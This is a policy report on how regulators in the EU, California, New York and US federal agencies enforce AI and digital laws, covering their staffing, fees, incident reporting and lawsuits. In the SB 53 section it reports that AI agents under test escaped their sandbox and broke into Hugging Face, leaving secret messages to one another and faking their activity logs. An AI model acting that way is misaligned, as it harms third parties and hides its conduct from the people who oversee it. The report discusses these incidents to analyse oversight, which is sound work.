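Several critics wanted faster and tougher action. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to the Commission's president and to Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Digital SME Alliance described Europe's initial response to the OpenAI incident as "silence". The MEP Axel Voss and four colleagues had raised a different concern in May, warning that the Office's duties were growing faster than its staff.

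The Commission argues that talking to developers works. An official told Soares that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their incidents to the Commission and then supplied documents without a formal demand. A company that expected a fine for every admission might not have come forward. Dialogue also takes fewer people than a contested case. If each contested case occupied a dozen staff, investigating both companies at once would take 24 of the 38 people on the AI safety team.

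The Commission also has legal reasons to be patient. If it lost its first case because the exemption applied, every developer would learn that the Office cannot act against models in testing. It would be better to spend a few more months finding out which models were involved and what the companies were using them for. The Commission has five years, so it has time to do this.

The argument for dialogue is weaker once the Office has judged a company's voluntary answers insufficient, as it did by mid-October. Developers release new models every few months, so if the Commission takes a year to decide whether a company contained one model properly, the company will probably be testing a very different one by then. The Office could shorten the delay without formal proceedings, either by using its evaluation powers while the legal question is still open or by asking for binding commitments on containment.

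The same Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, within months of those rules taking effect. Christoph notes that the team handling that law had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. The AI Office was therefore not obviously slow by the Commission's standards, and a formal case in December or January would put it on a similar timetable.

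Political pressure may also have contributed to the delays. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how much this threat affected its timing, but not every delay should be attributed to a shortage of staff.

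### Complaints, whistleblowers and missing figures

The Office opened three channels when its new powers took effect, one each for the public, whistleblowers and downstream companies. According to the European Commission, the public can use the Complaint Tool to report makers of AI systems under the Office's supervision. The Office promises to treat submissions through all three channels as confidential.

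None of these channels quite fits an organisation that somebody else's AI agent has hacked. The organisation is neither a customer nor an insider, and it can use the Complaint Tool only if the agent counts as an AI system that the Office supervises. It could still contact the Office in other ways, but a channel for victims would be worth adding because they hold evidence that the developer may not have, such as the server logs.

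The Whistleblower Tool may be the most useful of the three for the most advanced models, because employees know which tests their company skipped. Whether they use it depends on how safe they feel. The Future of Life Institute asked for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November. The draft regulation sets the procedure for cases about AI systems, not models. It was still unfinished three and a half months after the Office gained powers over those systems and opened the Complaint Tool to reports about them.

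The Commission does not appear to have published how many complaints or whistleblower reports it has received, so a quiet four months could mean that few people know the tools exist or that the Office is still working through a backlog. It has also not announced how many developers answered the August requests on time, or how many training summaries appeared as a result. Outsiders could check for the summaries, since developers have to publish them. The requests will have worked if most of the companies that received a letter have posted a summary by the spring.

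The published record is better evidence that the Office can handle paperwork than that it has technical skill. The Office identified companies with missing documents, wrote to more than 30 of them within weeks, and decided that two of the world's best-resourced AI companies had not given it enough information. New York City's DCWP did less in two years under its hiring law. An order for access to a model, followed by test results that the Commission was willing to defend in court, would be much better evidence that the Office can supervise the models themselves.

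## Who enforces the frontier AI laws of California and New York

California and New York have given their agencies a narrower job than the AI Office, which can demand access to a model and test it. Under both states' frontier AI laws, each large developer writes and publishes its own safety rules, and the state checks that the company follows them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting these laws into practice, explains that because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the power to verify what they claim. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

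### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis of the final bill, these large developers must do four things:

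1. Publish a "frontier AI framework" on their website, explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
2. Publish a transparency report before releasing a new model or a substantially changed one.
3. Send the state a summary, every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.
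4. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The summaries and incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to fires, earthquakes and other disasters. The law as the California Legislature enacted it recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

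- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

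Legislators amended the bill to narrow its list of incidents, limiting some kinds to those causing actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

Developers and members of the public can file reports through a secure website, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An incident report needs to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that Cal OES would share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade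 secrets.

Cal OES cannot fine anyone. According to the law firm O'Melveny, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Developers violate the law by failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, or failing to follow their own framework. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. The AI Act's maximum for a company that size would be $600 million, so California would have to prove 600 violations to match it.

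### The staff and money in California

California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, asked for eight posts for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries to enforce SB 53. According to the Senate analysis, these posts and outside consultants would cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The department said it could not cover these costs without new money.

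The estimate looks out of date. The same figures appear in an earlier committee analysis from the California Legislature, where the work they cover includes setting up a reporting system and reviewing incident reports. Legislators moved both jobs to Cal OES in September 2025. The department may therefore need fewer than eight posts for its remaining work, and the final analysis gives no cost for Cal OES.

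The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed $3 billion and 1,914 posts for Cal OES, and $1.3 billion and 6,093 posts for the Department of Justice, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). These totals don't show how many people work on SB 53. Most of the Cal OES money goes to disaster funding and other grants. Eight posts would be about one in 760 of those at the Department of Justice.

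For comparison, the department estimated that a separate 2025 bill, SB 69, would require 28 staff and $7 million a year. That bill proposed a team of AI specialists inside the department, according to the California Legislature. The difference in staffing suggests that the department did not expect its eight SB 53 posts to provide much in-house technical expertise.

At Cal OES, the reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which also helps public bodies across the state defend against hackers. In August 2026, its outreach focused on more than 1,300 water districts after a series of attacks on water systems in other states. A manager there could easily put helping a vulnerable water plant ahead of following up on a late risk summary.

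The centre may have gained some expertise, as Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since moved to Cal OES. But competition for such people is strong. Another of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

### What has happened under SB 53

The best evidence of how the law works in practice comes from a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, a few weeks after the news that AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a machine transcript of the hearing, records the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asking whether any reports had arrived through the new website. Jonathan Snow, who runs homeland security at Cal OES, did not give a number. He said his office was working with both companies and that the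 OpenAI incident had not met the law's threshold for a report.

Nobody outside the state government appears to know how many reports Cal OES has received. If developers file every three months, each should have sent three summaries by the end of September. Cal OES could publish the number without revealing anything confidential. It must publish its first anonymised report on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, but the law does not require that report to include the number of summaries. The report will also be hard to keep anonymous because the law covers so few companies.

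Cal OES was still writing its procedures in August, more than seven months after the law took effect. Snow told the committee that the cybersecurity centre was working out how to respond to a report and which agencies to involve. It had also begun briefing developers on their duties after the incidents. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

#### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

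OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the break-in doesn't fit any of the first three kinds of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The fourth kind is a closer call. Mission Local reported that the research group METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that it was not an evaluation meant to elicit deception. The state would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to prove when the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. Snow's conclusion may well be right, but reaching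 it requires a detailed understanding of what the agents did, and Cal OES had no SB 53 report from the company to work from.

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that a loss of control would have to put 50 lives or $1 billion at risk to meet the law's threshold. That is the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the enacted text also covers a loss of control that injures one person. A company's engineers could probably make the same mistake.

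In Anthropic's case, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. She suggested that lawmakers reconsider how much training a model needs before the rules apply. An outside firm was running the tests and had left the internet connection open. Its staff were well placed to notice this, but legislators had dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

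Cal OES defended the law's limits to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is reasonable, since a small office would learn little from many trivial reports. But if a model escapes its test environment and hacks a third party, the office would need to hear about it before a worse incident happens. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself had called for California's rules to go beyond reporting.

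#### Allegations and the attorney general

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that risk level and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the safeguards applied only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods and that its wording had been ambiguous. Fortune reported at the time that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

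To settle the dispute, an official would need a lawyer to interpret OpenAI's sentence, and then someone who can test the model to determine whether it was autonomous enough for the safeguards to apply. The case also shows why a developer might prefer a vague framework, since the state will struggle to prove that a company broke an unclear promise.

Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mission Local. He does not need SB 53 to investigate because he also enforces California's consumer and privacy laws. KQED notes that OpenAI's change to a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with his office, which may give him another way to pressure the company. Bonta appears not to have announced a result or sought any penalty under SB 53.

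### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

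The California and New York laws differ more in who enforces them than in what they require. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers have to register with the office, keep their details up to date and pay for its work. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a Wikipedia article, describes these payments as pro rata assessments, which means each developer pays a share of the office's costs. The department already funds its supervision of banks and insurers in much the same way, and the arrangement protects the office if the legislature doesn't fund it. But because so few developers pay, each has a strong interest in keeping the office small.

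| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general and, for some duties, the new office |
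| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who pays for the enforcer | Taxpayers | Developers, for the new office |
| Estimated or known staff | Eight posts requested by the Department of Justice, no figure for Cal OES | First full-time hire announced in September 2026 |

The penalty figures for New York come from AI Law Wiki (2026), which also lists a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file required disclosures. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about a minute. The fine is still useful because the office can prove the violation from its own register.

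New York's new office can also write rules, while SB 53 gives Cal OES only a narrow power to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York office's rule-making and enforcement powers as broad. In California, the technology department can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, and the legislature has to pass them. New York could therefore respond faster to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. A developer would probably challenge such a rule in court, arguing that a law about transparency does not allow it. The office would need people who could write and defend the rule.

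New York's AI oversight office started hiring late. It had its first full-time employee by 21 September, about 100 days before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November it had a name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and had opened registration for developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). One person can run a register of a few companies, but the office needs several people on a rota to act on a report that arrives with 24 hours' notice, possibly at a weekend.

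On 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI unit. It will enforce the RAISE Act and other state AI laws, investigate possible harms and help to develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Neither office appears to have published a staff number. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the two offices divide enforcement, so they will need to agree on who acts when a company breaks several duties at once. The state also risks hiring two sets of scarce specialists when one shared team would be enough.

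### What a small office can verify

Some of the duties are easy to check from a desk, while others would take a team of researchers.

| What the official wants to know | How to find out | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company published a framework? | Look at its website | None |
| Did a transparency report come out before the model did? | Compare two dates | None |
| Did the risk summary arrive on time? | Check the inbox against the agreed schedule | None |
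| Did the company report an incident on time? | Find out from its records when it discovered the incident | Investigative |
| Did the company follow its framework? | Compare internal records with each promise | Legal and technical |
| Is what the company says about a model's risks true? | Repeat some of the tests | Advanced technical |

If ten large developers filed every three months, Cal OES would receive 40 summaries a year. Spending two days reading each one would take 80 days, less than half of one person's working year. Repeating the tests would take many more people. The AI Office's safety team had an estimated 127 working days for each of 30 models a year, and spending that long on the same 30 models would take 19 people a full year. California's Department of Justice asked for eight people, including secretaries.

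SB 53 lets a company propose "another reasonable schedule" for its summaries, so an official has to check what each company arranged. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A company that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time to report.

Even with advanced technical skill, the state could not punish a company for a poor risk assessment. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but that framework can be weak as long as it covers the required topics. Technical evidence matters mainly when the state wants to prove that a statement was false. Even then, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the state would need an expert to explain why no competent developer could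 have believed them.

Companies can also lower their standards. According to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, as reported by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. SB 53 requires companies to make such changes publicly, which may embarrass them, but the state cannot enforce a promise after a company withdraws it.

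Independent auditors could do some of the technical checking. SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly outside audit. SB 53 does not, so outsiders see what a company chooses to show them. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Their findings about the agents' behaviour are valuable, but the state could not use them to determine whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

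The case for this design is that it costs little and produces a record. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, because rules written too early might lock in the wrong precautions. The law has already forced companies to write down promises that outsiders such as the Midas Project can check. But to gather evidence, the state must learn about incidents, and it learned of the most important ones of 2026 because companies volunteered them. The Carnegie report itself says California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and build up its testing capacity.

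### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was able to question the same companies without a frontier AI law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry that began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

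The FTC relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on how much computing power went into a model or whether anyone was hurt in an incident, so the FTC could open an inquiry into a case that Cal OES had decided was outside California's law.

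The FTC also had investigators, lawyers and a subpoena procedure before the incidents happened, while Cal OES was still writing its procedures. Its disadvantages are legal. The main victims in July were other organisations, so lawyers may argue over whether the harm counts as harm to consumers. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It has to obtain an order first, and can seek penalties if the company then breaks it. Such an order can be more demanding than California's $1 million fine. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

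General powers work better when companies have made specific public claims, as Texas found when it challenged a medical software company's advertised error rate. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish such claims. If a developer announced that it tested every model for a particular danger and then skipped the test, the FTC or a state attorney general could call the announcement deceptive. The frontier AI laws may therefore be more useful to established enforcers than one would expect from their small penalties.

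State attorneys general have already turned to these older laws. In August 2026, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face break-in. Their letter, published by MLex (2026), said the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Sending it did not require a frontier AI law, which Iowa does not have.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

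The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws while the FTC investigates the same developers. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework for AI, and Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill with provisions to override state rules, according to AI Law Wiki. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act a week later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes federal officials as actively opposed to state regulation of frontier AI. It also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws already passed.

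Congress has not overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no court appears to have blocked either law. A legal challenge could stop enforcement, as in Colorado, where a court order has kept the attorney general from enforcing the state's AI law. A short delay would do less harm in California, because its framework and reporting duties are already in force and companies have built systems to meet them. A suit filed this winter would do more damage in New York, where DIGIT would have to help defend the law while it was still hiring.

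The threat of a federal override can weaken enforcement even without a lawsuit. A specialist with an offer from an AI company has another reason to refuse a state job if Congress might abolish the office within a year. A developer unsure whether the law will last has less reason to build a good reporting system. Federal rules could also work alongside the state laws, since Cal OES and the New York office can each accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. Developers would then not have to file the same report twice, but the states would depend on a federal agency to pass the information on.

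How much authority the states would lose depends on how Congress worded the override. A law that cancelled only state rules written for AI would end the safety framework and incident reporting duties. Attorneys general could still investigate developers under the consumer protection statutes that the 15 cited in their letter, but developers would no longer have to publish any safety promises.

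## How privacy and platform regulators fared, and what private lawsuits add

Before it passed the AI Act, the EU gave two large digital laws to short-staffed enforcers. Its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. Since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Both laws are old enough to show how an enforcer develops after its first year.

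### The GDPR since 2018

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. If a company operates in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main European office leads cases against it and consults the others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit, settles their disagreements. Many American technology companies have their main European office in Ireland, so the Irish authority, in a country of about five million people, leads many of the largest cases.

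Data protection authorities started with few technical staff. In 2020 Brave, the maker of a privacy-focused web browser, counted only six with more than ten specialist technology investigators, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*. Seven EU countries had only one or two such investigators. Budgets have grown since, but most authorities told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that their resources were inadequate, according to the National Law Review's *EU Agency for Fundamental Right's Report on GDPR in Practice* (2024). Any agency has a reason to say this. In the EDPB's *Application of the GDPR successful, but sufficient resources are necessary* (2023), the authorities jointly judged the GDPR a success so far but still asked for more resources.

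New York City's DCWP received about two complaints in two years under its hiring law, while many EU privacy authorities received a record number in 2025, according to MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725, up from 555 the year before. He linked the rise to AI tools and declared most of the complaints inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. If deciding whether to accept each complaint takes an hour, that is about 340 working days, or 1.7 full-time staff for a year. The same could happen to AI enforcers if rejected job applicants start using chatbots to write complaints, and those complaints would still contain little about how the hiring software works.

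On average, 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities*. The rate was 6.84% in Slovakia and 0.03% in the Netherlands. A low rate doesn't prove weak enforcement, because an authority can often resolve a complaint by getting the company to hand over or delete someone's data. But companies' behaviour can hardly explain why Slovakia's rate was more than 200 times the Netherlands'. The authorities probably count cases differently and choose different remedies.

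The largest fines grew from €50 million, against Google in France in 2019, to €1.2 billion, against Meta in Ireland in 2023. Yearly totals depend heavily on single cases. Authorities issued €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026), and Ireland accounted for €531 million of that, almost all from one decision against TikTok. The Irish authority had opened that inquiry in September 2021, about three and a half years before the decision.

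Court challenges add more years. Meta was still contesting a 2022 decision on children's data on Instagram when the EDPB (2026) published its annual report. The EU's highest court ruled on WhatsApp's challenge to a 2021 decision in February 2026, but only on whether WhatsApp could bring the challenge. The EDPB was a party to 15 court cases in 2025, including three that the Irish authority had brought against it over the limits of the EDPB's powers.

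The authorities have also found cheap ways to share work. In 2025, 32 of them asked organisations how they handle requests to delete personal data, and 764 replied, about 24 per authority. The EDPB pays outside experts to write guides on auditing AI and to build free software that checks whether websites comply. National AI authorities could copy both methods, and a shared questionnaire would be especially useful to the smallest ones.

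### The Digital Services Act team

The DSA is a closer precedent for the AI Office, because the European Commission itself supervises the largest platforms and the same department houses both teams. According to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the DSA team grew from 29 people in March 2023 to 69 that December.

The AI Office's two enforcement teams had 72 people in July 2026, about as many as the DSA team had when it opened its first case. But the DSA team could also draw on outside staff. In the team's first 14 months, the Commission paid its in-house research centre €15 million for expertise on algorithms and risk assessment, twice what it spent on its own supervisory staff.

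| Year | Full-time staff on supervision (average) | Formal cases opened by year end, in total | Fee charged for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36 | 1 | €45.2 million |
| 2024 | 81 | 10 | €58.2 million |
| 2025 | 138 | 19 | €54.8 million |

The figures for later years come from the European Commission's second (2025) and third (2026) reports of the same title. The averages count only time spent on supervision, so they are lower than headcounts.

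#### How the fee works

A supervisory fee makes the regulated companies pay for their regulator. Under the DSA it works in four steps:

1. The Commission estimates what supervising the largest platforms and search engines will cost next year.
2. It divides the total among them according to their average monthly users in the EU.
3. It caps each company's share at 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year, as Euronews reported. A company with a profit of €20 billion pays at most €10 million.
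4. It spends the money on supervision, and takes any surplus or shortfall into account when it calculates a later fee.

The EU budget paid for the first year because the Commission had not yet collected a fee. The fee has since spared the team from competing with other programmes for money, but hiring was still slow. The Commission planned to spend €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, and about half of the difference was due to new staff arriving later than planned.

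The Commission recruited 80 people for the DSA in 2025, and 54 of them joined the department that includes the AI Office. So the Office's plan to add about 40 people in 2027 is realistic under the same pay rules. But many of the DSA recruits were lawyers, policy officers and project managers, who are easier to find than people who can test a frontier model.

Several platforms have challenged the fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Meta and TikTok, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025). These cases concerned how the Commission counted users, which it did partly with data from two outside firms, according to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). Eleven fee cases were pending by March 2026. They take up lawyers' time but have not interrupted the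 funding, since every company had paid its latest fee on time.

#### From opening a case to a fine

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. In May 2026, it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, 19 months after opening that case. It fined AliExpress €550 million in July, the largest fine so far, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

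A fine does not immediately fix the problem. The European Commission (2026) gave Temu three months to propose a plan. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide. X has appealed its fine.

Some cases are slower. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026. The Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. AI developers also write their own risk assessments, and Meta's record suggests that a company can file them for years without solving the problem they describe.

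### Letting people sue

Some laws give the people they protect a private right of action, which lets them sue a company that violates the law, without waiting for an agency to act.

The best-known American example of private enforcement in technology is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint or face scan, it must tell them in writing and get their written consent. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a suit over software that recognised faces in users' photos.

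The Illinois law gives people a financial reason to sue, whereas applicants who file a successful complaint under New York City's hiring law receive nothing. A company that scans 1,000 people without consent owes them at least $1 million, and a lawyer who takes a third of that has good reason to look for such companies.

The same incentive encourages opportunistic suits. In 2023 the Illinois court held that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose workers scanned their fingerprints on the job, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 people. A company facing that sum might settle even a weak case. The legislature changed the law in 2024 so that each person can generally recover only once. At $1,000 each, 9,500 people would receive $9.5 million, so getting consent would still be cheaper.

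#### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over AI in hiring was brought under existing discrimination laws. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that the company's tools disproportionately screen out applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. In May 2025 a federal judge let him invite other older applicants to join the age claim. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday had warned that this might mean notifying hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system.

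More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent everyone affected as a class, whose members would not each have to sign up. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

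Workday mainly argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says that employers make the decisions and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the hiring data did not include it. HR Dive reports that Workday also argues that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from unintentional bias, a view two federal appeals courts have taken. No court has ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

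The suit has already produced information that DCWP never gathered. According to the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 of the employers that rejected the plaintiffs had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. If those employers are typical, which nobody has shown, fewer than one in five Workday customers use these features. That would help explain why so few employers have published bias audits.

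Private suits can also continue when the government stops pursuing similar claims. The EEOC, the federal workplace discrimination agency, backed Mobley in court but had never brought an AI hiring case of its own, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing cases based on discriminatory effects alone, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports, but Mobley's case continued.

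Private lawsuits are slow and expensive. By March 2027 the two sides will have spent about four years in court and will still be arguing over who may sue together. Few rejected applicants could pay for that, so they depend on lawyers willing to work for years without a guaranteed fee. A company that has done nothing wrong also has to pay for its defence.

Private suits work better alongside an agency than in place of one. Most applicants were never told whether Workday's software scored them, so Workday can argue that there is no evidence it did. If an agency made employers send the notices that hiring laws already require, applicants would have that evidence before they sued.

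### How far this applies to frontier AI

A case against a frontier developer would probably take at least as long as the DSA cases. If the AI Office opened its first one in January 2027 and needed 19 to 24 months, it would finish between August 2028 and January 2029. A developer that releases three models a year would have released five or six more by then. The decision could still be useful if it concerned how the company tests and contains its models, since those practices outlast any single model. To restrict a dangerous model already on sale, the Office would need its faster powers.

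Evidence about AI models will also be harder to get. The Commission built part of its case against Temu on test purchases by an independent organisation, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026). Few people can establish whether a model would help someone build a weapon, which is much harder than ordering a toy and sending it to a laboratory.

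The DSA's supervisory fee would work well for AI model developers, although the AI Act does not appear to charge them one. DSA supervision cost about €308,000 per full-time employee in 2025, including computer systems and outside experts. At that rate, the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended would cost €49 million a year, or €4.9 million for each of ten developers. The cap on the fee would work better if it were based on revenue, because under the DSA's rule a developer that spent all its income on computing power and reported a loss would owe nothing.

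Private lawsuits can address only some frontier AI harms. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over the July break-in, using its own server logs as evidence. But if a developer skips testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge, nobody has been hurt yet, and American federal courts generally turn away plaintiffs who cannot show a concrete injury.

A catastrophe would leave many victims, and the developer could not pay them all. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. A regulator can require the precaution in advance if it has staff who can tell that the precaution is missing.
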